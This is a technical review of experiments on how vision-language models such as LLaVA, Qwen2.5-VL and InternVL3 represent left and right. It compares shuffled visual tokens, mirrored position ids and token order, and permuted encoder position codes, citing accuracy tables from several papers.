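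The two explanations predict different results when the encoder's position code is removed. If large norms suppress position in the language model, its position ids should matter as little as before. If the ids are merely redundant, they should begin to matter. In Cui and colleagues' experiments on InternVL3-2B, mirroring the ids changed 2.5% of left-right answers while the encoder code was intact and 20.5% once its width information was removed. This favours redundancy, but the second figure comes from only 44 questions that the model could still answer consistently, and the model was InternVL3, not LLaVA. Cui and colleagues also call one of their results consistent with the norm explanation, and note that they did not measure norms.

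Position information inside the tokens can't fully explain LLaVA-1.5's results, because shuffling would then have done little harm on the synthetic images. Probably the tokens contain some of the layout, the language model gets more of it from token order or position ids, and most CV-Bench questions don't require combining the two. Cui, Prakash and colleagues found two such sources of layout together in other models.

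### Larger losses in models that read charts

In October 2024, Lee and colleagues had already shuffled the tokens of three LLaVA models on ten benchmarks, repeating the experiment five times. They concluded that such models are largely insensitive to the order of visual tokens and process images "in a global manner". This is a fair description of LLaVA-1.5, which lost at most 3.5 points on any benchmark scored out of 100, but it fits the two later models, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, much less well.

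| Model | ChartQA (charts) | MathVista (visual mathematics) | AI2D (diagrams) | Mean change on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 16.92 → 14.08 | 24.70 → 21.20 | 53.34 → 52.69 | −1.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 66.06 → 34.55 | 32.00 → 21.70 | 64.02 → 64.02 | −4.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 93.52 → 58.26 | 61.80 → 53.50 | 81.25 → 75.58 | −8.4 |

The means in the last column leave out the tenth benchmark, MME, because its scores run to nearly 2,000 and would dominate the mean. Lee and colleagues' published averages are hard to use. For LLaVA-1.5, they report a loss of 0.19 in the text but 0.59 in the table. For the two later models, the published averages (losses of 2.71 and 9.40) match the mean of all ten changes, with MME's raw points included. The same calculation for LLaVA-1.5 gives a gain of 1.5, because its MME score rose by 24.5 points after the shuffle.

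Lee and colleagues attribute LLaVA-OneVision's larger losses to its number of visual tokens, 729 compared with 576 for LLaVA-1.5. The difference seems too small to matter this much, and it doesn't explain why LLaVA-NeXT lost almost half of its ChartQA score. A simpler explanation is that LLaVA-1.5 could barely read charts even before the tokens were shuffled. Its training data contained no charts, mathematics or diagrams, whereas the data for both later models included them. Reading a chart means joining digits into numbers and matching labels to bars, and a model that has learned to do this relies more on token order.

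LLaVA-1.5 also looks more robust to shuffling than it is, because it often gives a default answer that shuffling doesn't change. Lee and colleagues found that it replied "1" to 81% of MathVista questions without answer options, compared with 50% for LLaVA-NeXT and 12% for LLaVA-OneVision.

Another of their experiments helps to distinguish the effect of losing the layout from the effect of disrupting the model's processing. One model described each MathVista image and another generated a new image from the description, which destroyed most of the numbers and formulas. LLaVA-NeXT scored 27.7 with these substitutes, but only 21.7 with the original images and shuffled tokens. Losing only the layout should not be worse than losing the detailed contents of the image, so the shuffle probably also disrupted the model's processing. LLaVA-OneVision scored higher with shuffled tokens (53.5) than with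 the substitutes (37.0), so it evidently still got a lot of correct detail from the shuffled tokens.

### Shuffling pieces of the picture

Lee and colleagues shuffled pieces of the images themselves, on grids with 2, 4, 8 or 14 pieces to a side, so the encoder's position code, the position ids and the token order all matched the new layout. A model that follows layout should then answer according to the rearranged image. Shuffling the tokens instead makes the positions encoded in them conflict with those the language model assigns, so the model's answer depends on which positions influence it more.

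In tests on four benchmarks, LLaVA-OneVision was sensitive to shuffled image pieces on MathVista and AI2D, whereas LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT lost very little on MathVista. The LLaVA-NeXT result is odd because shuffling its tokens had lowered its score on the same benchmark by 10.3 points, and shuffling the image damages a chart at least as much. One possible reason is that the language model receives a consistent, if meaningless, image when the pieces are shuffled, but contradictory positions when the tokens are.

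The 14 by 14 grid also disrupts the contents of individual patches. LLaVA-1.5 has 24 patches to a row, which divide evenly into 2, 4 or 8 pieces but not 14. With 14 pieces to a row, many patches contain parts of two unrelated pieces, with edges that no object in the picture has. Any decline from the 8 by 8 to the 14 by 14 grid may therefore be due as much to these mixed patches as to the lost arrangement. None of the four benchmarks sorts its questions by spatial relation, so the results don't show whether any answers about left or right changed to match the pieces' new positions.

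### Models trained on shuffled tokens

A model trained only on ordered tokens may do worse on shuffled ones simply because they are unfamiliar. *Pts3D-LLM* (2025) reduces this problem by shuffling tokens during training as well. Its models answer questions about rooms, caption objects and locate objects from descriptions, using 32 views of each room. The researchers added features from a 3D encoder and an encoding of each patch's 3D position to its token, so each token includes information about where its content lies in the room. They then compared the normal patch order with a new random order at every forward pass.

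Each score is a percentage of Video-3D LLM's score, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. Video-3D LLM is the earlier model that the paper builds on.

| Order of tokens | All tasks | Locating objects | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patches of the 32 views, normal order | 101.1 | 102.8 | 98.8 | 100.3 |
| All patches of the 32 views, random order | 97.0 | 99.4 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
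| Sample of 4,096 points, patch order | 98.9 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 99.7 |
| Sample of 4,096 points, random order | 94.3 | 97.5 | 84.9 | 96.2 |
| Sample of 4,096 points, grouped by object | 100.5 | 101.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Shuffling the tokens randomly lowered the overall score by more than four points with either kind of token, even though the models had trained on shuffled tokens and every token contained its own 3D position. A stable order therefore still helps when tokens contain their positions. However, the backbone had learned from ordered video before this training, and the paper acknowledges that this may favour video-like sequences.

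The best order for the sampled points grouped the tokens inside each detected object's box and moved these groups to the end of the list, which raised the caption score by 3.4 points over patch order. This order gives less information about where things are in the image and more about which tokens belong to the same object. At least part of the benefit of order in these models therefore comes from grouping, and a model can depend on order for grouping without using it to tell left from right.

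### Reorderings sorted by relation

Cui and colleagues report separate results for left-right and above-below questions after reordering the visual tokens of Qwen2.5-VL. Each token kept its own position id, so only the causal order changed. They counted changed answers instead of measuring accuracy, so gains and losses could not cancel out.

In one test, listing the tokens column by column instead of row by row changed 3.1% of left-right answers in the 3B model and 3.9% in the 7B model, but 7.9% and 15.4% of above-below answers, respectively. This difference would make sense if the token order gives the model some information about vertical position. When tokens are listed row by row, a small object higher in the image always comes before a lower one. When they are listed column by column, it comes first only if it is also further left or in the same column.

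They also shuffled whole rows at random, which scatters an object less than shuffling single tokens because the tokens in each row stay together. On the geometry-consistent above-below questions, this changed 12.5% of the answers in the 3B model and 11.2% in the 7B model. As with random column shuffles, a model that relied only on the order of the rows would change about half of its answers. So at most about a quarter of these answers followed the order of the rows, and fewer if disruption caused some of the changes.

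## Mirroring token order and position ids in the language model

Mirroring the visual tokens keeps each object intact, unlike randomly shuffling them, and gives the language model a complete new layout. Cui and colleagues mirrored the tokens of Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 after encoding, so the pixels and token contents stayed the same. They mirrored only the token order, only the position ids, or both.

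In the 4 by 4 grid from the first section, the row with the cup and the plate contains four tokens, which M-RoPE gives the width ids 0 to 3. The edits change that row as follows:

| Edit | Row 1 as it enters the language model | Width ids in that order |
|---|---|---|
| None | cup, 5, 6, plate | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Order only | plate, 6, 5, cup | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Ids only | cup, 5, 6, plate | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
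| Both | plate, 6, 5, cup | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

The order-only edit keeps the RoPE offset between any two tokens and changes only which tokens the causal mask lets each one attend to. The cup's token can now attend to the plate's, instead of the reverse. The id-only edit reverses the offsets and leaves the mask's effect unchanged. With both edits, the tokens have the order and position ids they would have after a real flip, but their contents still come from the original image.

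### Almost no left-right answers change

On CV-Bench, Cui and colleagues found that mirroring either the token order or the position ids changed far fewer than half of the model's left-right answers. If the model were guessing, 50% would be expected to change, and if it followed the mirrored layout, all of them would.

| Model | Geometry-consistent questions | Changed by mirrored ids | Changed by mirrored order |
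|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 186 | 0.5% | 2.3% (of all 383 questions) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 327 | 0.3% | 2.9% (of all 383 questions) |
| InternVL3-2B | 244 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 335 | 1.2% | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 344 | 2.0% | 0.3% |

The highest rate for mirrored ids in this table amounts to six or seven changed answers. Some of these changes come from exact ties between the two options. Without the tied questions, the rate falls to zero in both Qwen2.5-VL models and to 1.7% in InternVL3-2B.

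The few changes under mirrored token order don't look directional either. Reversing the rows, a control that keeps the left-right order within each row, changed 3.7% of the left-right answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 4.4% in the 7B model, slightly more than reversing the columns did. Mirroring token order and position ids together changed only 2.3% in each model, so neither seems to compensate for the other when the encoder's position code is intact.

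Mirroring the position ids still changed few answers when Cui and colleagues reversed the answer options or gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B each image as a video of four identical frames. On What'sUp, mirroring the ids changed at most 1.5% of the geometry-consistent left-right answers, and mirroring token order changed none in Qwen3-VL-4B. The highest rate of changed answers in these tests was 2.8%, for InternVL3-2B with its default tiling. The 95% intervals for the CV-Bench rates reach about 5%, and 5.8% with tiling, so the ids may still make a small contribution.

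The language model still matters for spatial questions. Cui and colleagues tested SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fine-tuned for spatial reasoning. Combining its language model with the original vision encoder raised accuracy on the CV-Bench relation questions from 76.1% to 85.3%, while combining its encoder with the original language model gave only 72.0%. Yet mirroring the ids changed none of SpatialLadder's left-right answers. Fine-tuning had apparently made its language model better at using the encoder's output, without making it use the ids to determine direction.

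### How far a mirrored id turns a token

For Qwen2.5-VL, the id result is weak evidence, because its width ids turn a token by at most 0.000178 radians per column. In an image 36 visual tokens wide, a token at the edge moves by 35 columns, and its rotation changes by

$$35 \times 0.000178 \approx 0.0062 \text{ radians},$$

or about a third of a degree. The offset between two tokens at opposite edges goes from +35 to −35, so the angle between them changes by twice as much, 0.0125 radians.

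The effect on the score follows from the geometry of RoPE. A pair of numbers in the query and the matching pair in the key contribute the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them. If the mirror changes that angle by $\delta$, then

$$\left|\cos(\theta+\delta)-\cos\theta\right| \le |\delta| .$$

The mirror changes a width pair's contribution by at most about 1.2% of its maximum possible value. Unless these pairs are very long, a model would give the same answers whether or not it had learned to use the width ids.

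InternVL3-2B provides a much better test because its language model uses one-dimensional ids, so every rotation speed, including the fast ones, applies to them. In the main runs each image has 16 columns of visual tokens, and the mirror moves an id by up to 15 places. The fastest pair turns by one radian per place, so a 15-place move rotates it by more than two full turns. Averaged over all pairs and tokens, with full turns removed, the rotation changes by 0.32 radians, or 18 degrees. This is about fifty times the largest change in Qwen2.5-VL, but only 2.5% of the answers changed. A similar percentage changed in Qwen3-VL-4B, which assigns some of the fast rotations to width.

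InternVL3's training with varying steps between position ids may have made it insensitive to their exact values. But the same mirroring of the ids does change its answers once the encoder's width code is removed, so the language model still uses these ids.

The test of token order doesn't depend on rotation speeds, but row-by-row order conveys little about left and right. The order of two objects' tokens shows which object is further left only if they share a row. Otherwise, a language model would have to combine order with information about where rows begin, and the encoder normally makes that unnecessary. Mirroring only the order also changes little for each token. In a 16 by 16 grid, a token gains or loses at most 15 of the visual tokens it can attend to.

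### When the encoder doesn't settle the direction

Cui and colleagues repeated the mirroring after removing the encoder's width code, to test whether the language model could fall back on token order and position ids. Left-right accuracy fell to about 50%, and only 47 geometry-consistent questions remained in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 44 in InternVL3-2B and three in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Independent guesses on the original and flipped images would have left about 96 in each model, so the models must often have given both images the same answer.

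| Edit, with the encoder's width code removed | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored ids | 6.4% (3 answers) | 20.5% (9 answers) |
| Mirrored order | 25.5% (12 answers) | 29.5% (13 answers) |
| Both | 29.8% (14 answers) | 29.5% (13 answers) |

These rates are roughly ten times those with the encoder intact. The low figure for position ids in Qwen2.5-VL-7B also fits the angle argument, because the model's width ids have almost no effect on attention, and its token order does not depend on rotation.

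It is less clear that the changed answers follow the mirrored layout. A rate of 30% could also arise if the edit turned 60% of the answers into guesses. Without the width code, the model may be so unsure of many answers that any disturbance could change them. The 95% intervals are also wide because there are so few questions, running from 19% to 44% for both edits together in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Even if every changed answer did follow the mirrored layout, most of the remaining correct answers did not depend on order or ids. Removing the width code therefore reveals at most a weak backup, and overall accuracy stays near chance.

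Cui, Prakash and colleagues, who found a similar backup in other models, also traced how a model uses an object's rank, such as second from the left. They ran Qwen2-VL-7B on two images of coloured squares and copied the vector of the question's last token from the first run into the second. When they copied it at layers 20 to 22, the model named the colour of the square in the second image that had the same rank as the first image's answer. From layer 23 on, it named the colour from the first image. The language model thus selects an object by rank before retrieving its colour, wherever the rank comes from.

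Cui and colleagues withheld part of the image layout from InternVL3-2B's encoder without changing the encoder itself. They cut each image into a left and a right half and had the model encode the halves separately. The encoder numbers the columns of each half from zero, so a cup in the middle of the left half and a plate in the middle of the right half get the same column code. Apart from clues in the picture, only the order and position ids of the two halves in the language model indicate which is left and which is right.

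On the validation part of CV-Bench, this split lowered left-right accuracy from 73.1% to 66.7%, and swapping the two tiles lowered it further to 63.0%. The percentages fit a set of 108 questions, so the swap reduced the number of correct answers by a net of only four. The option scores give firmer evidence. The log-odds of the correct answer fell by 0.643 on average (95% interval 0.395 to 0.901), which nearly halves the odds. The language model evidently uses the order of the tiles, though this test changes their order and position ids together.

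By default, InternVL3 adds a thumbnail of the whole image to the tiles. With the thumbnail, reversing the token order across the image, including the tile columns, changed only 2.8% of the geometry-consistent answers. This makes sense because the encoder processes the thumbnail as a single picture, so its tokens can convey the full left-right layout. Cui and colleagues point to a parallel in video, where reversing the frames harms performance on questions about time far more than editing the position encodings does. As with separate tiles, an encoder that processes frames one by one cannot supply their order.

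### Models retrained with a different order

Earlier evidence that token order matters came from retraining models. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one LLaVA model with the visual tokens in the usual order and another with the order reversed, starting at the bottom right corner. They then pasted each of 3,000 cropped objects onto a grey background, at each of 144 positions, and asked whether the object was in the image, which it always was.

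The ordinary model recognised objects best in the lower part of the image. It was right 1,013 times out of 3,000 for the top left corner, but over 1,500 times at several positions near the bottom. The reversed model did better in the upper part, with 1,226 correct answers for the top left corner. For the bottom right corner, it was right 1,091 times, compared with 1,154 for the ordinary model.

Xing and colleagues attribute this to RoPE, which tends to weaken attention as the distance between two tokens grows. The question follows the image, so the last visual tokens are the closest to it. But reversing the list also changes which parts of the image each token can attend to, because under the causal mask the last tokens can attend to the most of the image. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes. With either cause, the result concerns whether a model detects an object, not which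 side it places it on. A model could miss more cups near the top of an image and still correctly report whether the ones it detects are left or right of a plate.

Xing and colleagues gave visual tokens concentric position ids to bring them all closer to the question. Tokens are numbered by square ring, from the edge of the image inwards, so a 24 by 24 grid needs 12 ids instead of 576. Tokens in the same ring share an id and can attend to each other, and inner rings can attend to outer ones.

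This design has a consequence for left and right that they did not test. Mirroring the grid maps every ring onto itself, so neither the ids nor the mask can distinguish a token on the left from its counterpart on the right. The language model can distinguish them only by their contents. The retrained model nevertheless scored 128.33 out of 200 on MME's position questions, against 114.00 for the baseline, and 63.1% on GQA, against 62.0%. These scores don't isolate left-right questions, but they give no sign that removing direction from the ids and mask hurt the model's performance.

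*MCA-LLaVA* (2025) later replaced distance along the token list with Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus the number of columns between two tokens. This distance is also the same for a token's left and right neighbours.

Some of the evidence that a flat list of tokens harms spatial reasoning comes from another set of retrained models. Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch*, trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 with four different vision encoders, each with and without 2D-RoPE, which rotates queries and keys according to row and column. The table gives the change in accuracy from adding 2D-RoPE. VSR asks whether a statement about a spatial relation in a picture is true, and CountBenchQA asks for the number of objects.

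| Encoder | CV-Bench 2D | VSR | CountBenchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.0% → 44.3% | 55.8% → 57.2% | 46.8% → 29.0% |
| SigLIP | 41.2% → 42.5% | 54.9% → 57.7% | 58.1% → 48.3% |
| SigLIP2 | 44.2% → 41.5% | 52.7% → 56.5% | 53.2% → 40.2% |
| AIMv2 | 46.6% → 43.2% | 56.2% → 60.3% | 73.9% → 71.9% |

Alam and colleagues call the effect mixed, but with every encoder, accuracy rose on VSR, by 1.4 to 4.1 points, and fell on CountBenchQA. CV-Bench 2D tests both relations and counting, so its losses may come mostly from the counting questions. The gains on VSR are small, however, and even the best score is only ten points above guessing.

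It is also unclear which carrier they changed. *Spatial Reasoning is Not a Free Lunch* places 2D-RoPE in the attention that combines image and text, which would make it a change to the position ids. The same group's *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports identical scores but concludes that the change was in the image encoder's attention. Either way, retraining can show which arrangement helps a model learn, while editing a finished model shows which carriers its answers depend on.

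### Why shuffles and mirrors seem to disagree

The mirrors barely change left-right answers, but randomly shuffling the tokens of LLaVA-1.5 sharply lowered its accuracy on the coloured shapes of Qi and colleagues. Much of the difference is probably due to the shuffle being a more severe edit. A width mirror keeps neighbouring tokens next to each other and moves each token by at most 23 places. A random shuffle of 576 tokens moves them 192 places on average, and two given neighbours have only about a one in 290 chance of ending up side by side. A model that needs adjacent tokens to recognise a shape would therefore cope with the mirror and fail after the shuffle, even if it did not use token order or position ids to judge direction.

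In an extreme example of such disruption, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the position ids of all tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including those of the words, and its accuracy on What'sUp fell from 86.7% to 2.9%. But its accuracy on questions about object attributes, which involve no spatial relation, fell about as far, from 90.8% to 1.6%.

The effect also depends on the model. In a milder version of this test, Zhang and colleagues found that shuffling ids in the language model lowered What'sUp accuracy by one point in LLaVA-OneVision but by 28 points in Mono-InternVL-2B. Mono-InternVL-2B integrates visual processing into the language model instead of relying on a separate, fully developed encoder, so its language model has to work out more of the layout. The comparison needs caution because Mono-InternVL-2B started at only 37.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and because Zhang and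 colleagues are inconsistent about whether they changed the ids of visual tokens or only those of text.

The effect can vary between tasks within one model. The shuffle that lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score by one point on What'sUp lowered it by 14 on spatial questions about COCO photographs. These photographs often contain many objects, and the ids may help the language model find the relevant ones but not tell which is on the left. Cui and colleagues suggest a similar distinction to explain why the ids seem to serve as coordinates for spatial reasoning in *IVC-Prune* (2026), even though mirroring them doesn't reverse left-right answers.

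When a model can answer benchmark questions through shortcuts, the benchmark may not show that it also uses position. This is probably why shuffling the visual tokens barely affected LLaVA-1.5 on CV-Bench. Shortcuts can't explain the mirror results on What'sUp, where the answers didn't change even though every object appears in every arrangement.

Cui and colleagues did not test LLaVA-1.5, so the results could differ because of the models or because of the edits. Mirroring the order and position ids of LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens on the coloured shapes would help separate these explanations. If its left-right answers reversed, its language model would be inferring left and right from token order and position ids. If the answers stayed the same, the shuffle must have caused errors in some other way, most likely by breaking up the shapes.

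## Permuting the position code inside the vision encoder

Mirroring the position ids or token order in the language model changed almost no left-right answers while the encoder's position code was intact. Cui and colleagues also mirrored the encoder's column code while leaving the pixels, position ids and token order unchanged. Most left-right answers then switched to the answers the model gives when the image itself is flipped.

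### Why a mirrored code resembles a flipped image

This result follows in part from how an encoder works. Apart from the position code, a transformer with attention across the whole image treats all patches alike, so reordering the patches together with their codes only reorders its output. Let $E(x, c)$ be the output for patches $x$ with codes $c$, and let $\pi$ reverse the columns. Then $E(\pi x, \pi c) = \pi E(x, c)$. Reversing the columns twice restores the original order, so replacing $x$ with $\pi x$ gives

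$$E(x, \pi c) = \pi\, E(\pi x, c).$$

The left side of the equation is the width mirror, and the right side is the output for an image whose patches have moved to the mirrored columns, with the tokens listed in reverse column order. In the 4 by 4 grid, the cup's token gets the contents it would have if the cup were in column 3, but it still enters the language model at place 4. A language model that takes little left-right information from token order or ids should therefore answer as if the cup and the plate had swapped sides.

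Permuting the position code only approximates a real flip. The picture inside each patch keeps its orientation, so the cup's handle still points the same way. In Qwen2.5-VL, the attention windows and each two-by-two block that the encoder merges into one token also stay in place. Cui and colleagues expected many answers to change and ran the test to find out how many.

### Agreement with the real flip

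The table shows their CV-Bench results. The two agreement columns cover all 383 left-right questions, and the last two cover only geometry-consistent items.

| Model | Encoder position code | Mirror agrees with real flip | Original answer agrees with real flip | Left-right answers changed | Above-below answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | rotations | 87.5% | 46.0% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
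| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | rotations | 93.2% | 8.6% | 95.4% | 5.1% |
| InternVL3-2B | table | 84.3% | 19.8% | 88.5% | 7.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | table | 93.2% | 8.6% | 95.5% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | table and rotations | 89.6% | 6.3% | 93.9% | 3.1% |

The effect hardly depends on the kind of position code and is specific to one axis, since few above-below answers change. It also persists with tiled images and video. With InternVL3-2B's default tiling, mirroring the code within each tile and the thumbnail changed 86.2% of the geometry-consistent answers. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B received each image as a video of four identical frames, 96.0% of these answers changed.

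In a converse test, Cui and colleagues flipped the pixels and then reversed the encoder's column code and the language model's width ids, so that each patch had its original position code but mirrored content. The answer moved away from the flipped-image answer on 84.1% of the left-right questions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 76.0% in InternVL3-2B and 91.4% in Qwen3-VL-4B. When position code and patch content conflict, these models mostly answer according to the code. The figure for Qwen2.5-VL-3B was only 42.8%, but this model often gives the same answer for an image and its mirror image, so fewer of its answers could move.

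Qwen2.5-VL-3B also defaults to "left", which accounts for part of its result in the table. After the main runs, Cui and colleagues grouped the changed answers by the model's original answer. The mirror changed every answer that had been "right" but only 62.2% of those that had been "left", and the share of left-right questions answered "left" rose from 71.0% to 82.2%. The gap remained when "left" was the second option, so the bias is towards the word, not its position in the list. The other models show little of this bias. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, the mirror changed 92.8% of the "left" answers and 97.7% of the "right" ones.

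### Tests with more than two possible answers

On What'sUp, the width mirror changed 99–100% of the geometry-consistent left-right answers. The share that moved to the mirror relation was 72.1% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 82.3% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 90.6% in Qwen3-VL-4B and 94.9% in InternVL3-2B. Cui and colleagues made this share their main measure for What'sUp only after the runs, but it is far above the one third expected by chance when a changed answer can go to three other relations. The remaining changes in the two Qwen2.5-VL models went to "on" or "under", which mirroring the width does not explain.

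Two other tests, whose answers they analysed after the fact, allow a much larger range of replies. In one, Qwen2.5-VL drew a box around an object described in words, such as "the person on the left", in photographs that had a similar object on the other side. Under the width mirror, 57.3% of the 7B model's boxes and 56.4% of the 3B model's matched the box the same model drew when the image itself was flipped. Without the mirror, the rates were 3.8% and 5.7%. Two boxes match if their overlap is at least half of the area they cover together. A match by luck is unlikely, so these answers are good evidence of layout-following.

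In the other test, the models read images of single printed words. Mirroring the position codes reduced accuracy to zero, but 32–34% of the replies began with the first letters of the word spelled backwards, compared with 3–4% for a control word. This suggests that mirroring tends to reverse the order of the letters. It also damages the letters, probably because each one spans several patches whose codes no longer match their content.

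### Half-grid shifts and random column shuffles

If the models simply follow the column order in the encoder code, other rearrangements should change answers when, and only when, they reverse the order of the two objects. The evidence is mixed. On CV-Bench, the half-grid shift changed 77.6–84.0% of the geometry-consistent left-right answers, although it keeps the order of any two objects in the same half of the image. The mirror had a larger effect than the shift and the average random shuffle, by at least 15 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B, but by only 3.2 points in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 4.5 in InternVL3-2B. For these two smaller models, the 95% intervals for the difference include zero.

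In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random column shuffles changed half as many answers as the mirror did. This could happen whether the model was following the shuffled layout or guessing, so the table separates shuffles that keep the order of the two objects from those that reverse it. Cui and colleagues made this split after the fact, on the 117 to 202 questions per model for which they could locate both objects.

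| Model | Answers changed when the order stays | Extra changes when the order reverses (95% interval) | Answers changed by the mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.1% | 18.9 points (8.7 to 28.8) | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.2% | 31.0 points (23.4 to 38.8) | 96.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | 43.5% | 26.1 points (16.9 to 34.9) | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 16.6% | 28.0 points (20.7 to 35.2) | 93.6% |

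All four differences are clearly above zero, so the new column order affects the answers. Between 19% and 31% of the answers follow the layout, according to the formula for mixed patterns given earlier. Many of the others change even when the two objects stay in order. Some of these changes look like disruption. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, 40 answers changed under all three random shuffles, but the objects were reversed all three times in only five of those questions.

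The formula probably underestimates layout-following because it treats each object as if it occupied one column. Suppose the cup and the plate each cover four columns of a 16-column grid. A random shuffle scatters the columns of both objects, but Cui and colleagues' split depends only on where the two centre columns go. In about a third of the shuffles that keep the centre columns in order, the objects' average columns switch sides. A model that judged by average position would change its answer in those cases, but the split would classify the order as unchanged.

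Scattering could also explain a result from Cui and colleagues' post hoc analysis of What'sUp. Of the left-right answers changed by random shuffles, only 3–39% changed to the mirror relation in the Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL models, mostly below the one third expected by chance. After the half-grid shift, which mostly keeps objects whole, 67–97% of the changed answers changed to the mirror relation across all four models. When a shuffle mixes the columns of a mug with those of a chair, neither object is clearly to the left of the other, and "on" or "under" may describe the result better. But scattering can't be the full explanation, because the mirror permutation keeps the objects apart and 27.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's geometry-consistent answers still changed to "on" or "under".

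The half-grid shift also helps test whether a model compares the two objects or only checks which half of the image the first one is in. The shift moves every object to the other half, so a model that relies on the half should change its answer every time. InternVL3-2B comes close, changing 96.8% of its answers when the shift kept the objects in order and 82.6% when it reversed them. In the three Qwen models, the share of changed answers was 27 to 50 percentage points higher when the shift reversed the order than when it kept it, which fits a comparison between the objects better.

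The type of position code may be one reason for this difference. InternVL3's table gives each patch an absolute column, whereas the rotations in Qwen2.5-VL depend only on offsets between patches. The shift doesn't change the offset between two objects in the same half. Qwen3-VL has both kinds of code and behaves like Qwen2.5-VL here. A model may also have both relative and absolute position information available. Cui, Prakash and colleagues copied the encoder's output for coloured squares from one image into another, and found that the squares' rank and their absolute position both had substantial effects.

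### Shuffled codes and default coordinates

In *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how shuffling the encoder's position code affects a model that has to give the coordinates of a point, such as a button in a screenshot. With shuffled codes, the points predicted by Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B clustered together. The average distance between two predictions was about 0.16 of the image diagonal, compared with 0.40–0.44 with the code intact. In one example with the target at (659, 857), the model predicted (1024, 512) with the normal code and (1024, 356) with a shuffled one.

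Tao and colleagues compare the distance of 0.16 with a baseline of 0.52 for random points. This baseline appears to be a mistake, since 0.52 is the average distance between two random points in a unit square. They divide the distances between predictions by the diagonal, and doing the same for the baseline gives about 0.37. Their comparison with the intact code is also unclear. They define the distance as being between predictions for the same input, but their models always choose the most likely next token, so repeated runs with an intact code should give identical points. The distances of 0.40–0.44 must come from comparing different inputs.

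Even so, 0.16 is well below the corrected baseline. The targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, the benchmark they use, cover only 0.07% of the screen on average. A model that followed the shuffled layout would therefore point to widely different places, so the clustering suggests that the model is giving a default answer. In Cui and colleagues' box test, by contrast, the width mirror moved most boxes to where they would be in the flipped image.

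Tao and colleagues use the default to correct the model's normal output. At each digit of a coordinate, they run the model with the normal code and with several shuffled ones, and then lower the scores of digits that are likely under the shuffled codes:

$$\log p_{\text{new}}(v) = \log p_{\text{normal}}(v) - \alpha\, \overline{\log p_{\text{shuffled}}(v)} + \text{constant}.$$

Here $v$ is a digit, the bar denotes an average over shuffles, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 11.6% to 13.3% in the 3B model and from 18.5% to 19.1% in the 7B model. These small gains suggest that the default also affects some answers when the code is intact.

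### Removing the code

Cui and colleagues removed the column code by giving all columns the same number in Qwen2.5-VL and by replacing each entry of the position table in InternVL3-2B with the average of its row. Left-right accuracy fell to between 48.0% and 50.1% in the three models they tested. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the drop reflects the collapse to "left" described earlier, which they found only in a later analysis.

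According to Cui and colleagues, Liu and Chen's *Where Vision Controls the Answer* (2026) reports a double dissociation on computer-generated scenes, in which removing the encoder's width information affects one axis and removing its height information affects the other. Liu and Chen also traced the answer through the visual tokens in an early part of the language model, and used mirrored images to extend that analysis to photographs, including those in What'sUp.

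In September 2025, Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of the encoder with the language model. They either set position information to zero or shuffled it, and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on What'sUp, spatial questions about COCO photographs, and questions about object attributes, which need no layout.

Their paper is unclear about which tokens the language-model edits changed. According to the caption of the main table, edits marked with an asterisk change both words and visual tokens, and all others change only words. This can't be true of the encoder edits, because the encoder receives no words. It is also unlikely to be true of the language-model edits. Blanking all three ids of the words would remove the rotations that distinguish their order, yet the unmarked version of this edit raised What'sUp accuracy from 86.7% to 90.5%. The marked version, which changes both words and visual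 tokens, reduced it to almost zero. The unmarked edits therefore almost certainly changed only visual tokens, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe a similar edit in LLaVA-OneVision.

The paper's main table also swaps the labels for blanking and shuffling the encoder's position code in its single-image results for this model. The table below uses the labels from the appendix, and averages results over the two halves of What'sUp and over the two types of COCO question.

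| Edit | Tokens changed | What'sUp | COCO | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 86.7% | 87.3% | 90.8% |
| Language model: shuffle all three ids | words and visual tokens | 2.9% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Language model: shuffle height and width ids | words and visual tokens | 80.8% | 76.8% | 90.6% |
| Language model: shuffle all three ids | probably visual tokens | 81.2% | 81.4% | 87.9% |
| Language model: shuffle height and width ids | probably visual tokens | 89.5% | 85.1% | 90.6% |
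| Language model: blank all three ids | probably visual tokens | 90.5% | 86.5% | 89.5% |
| Encoder: blank rows and columns | patches | 9.0% | 34.9% | 85.9% |
| Encoder: shuffle rows and columns | patches | 9.7% | 44.0% | 82.8% |
| Encoder: blank columns | patches | 21.0% | 43.4% | 89.1% |
| Encoder: shuffle columns | patches | 15.2% | 40.2% | 86.7% |

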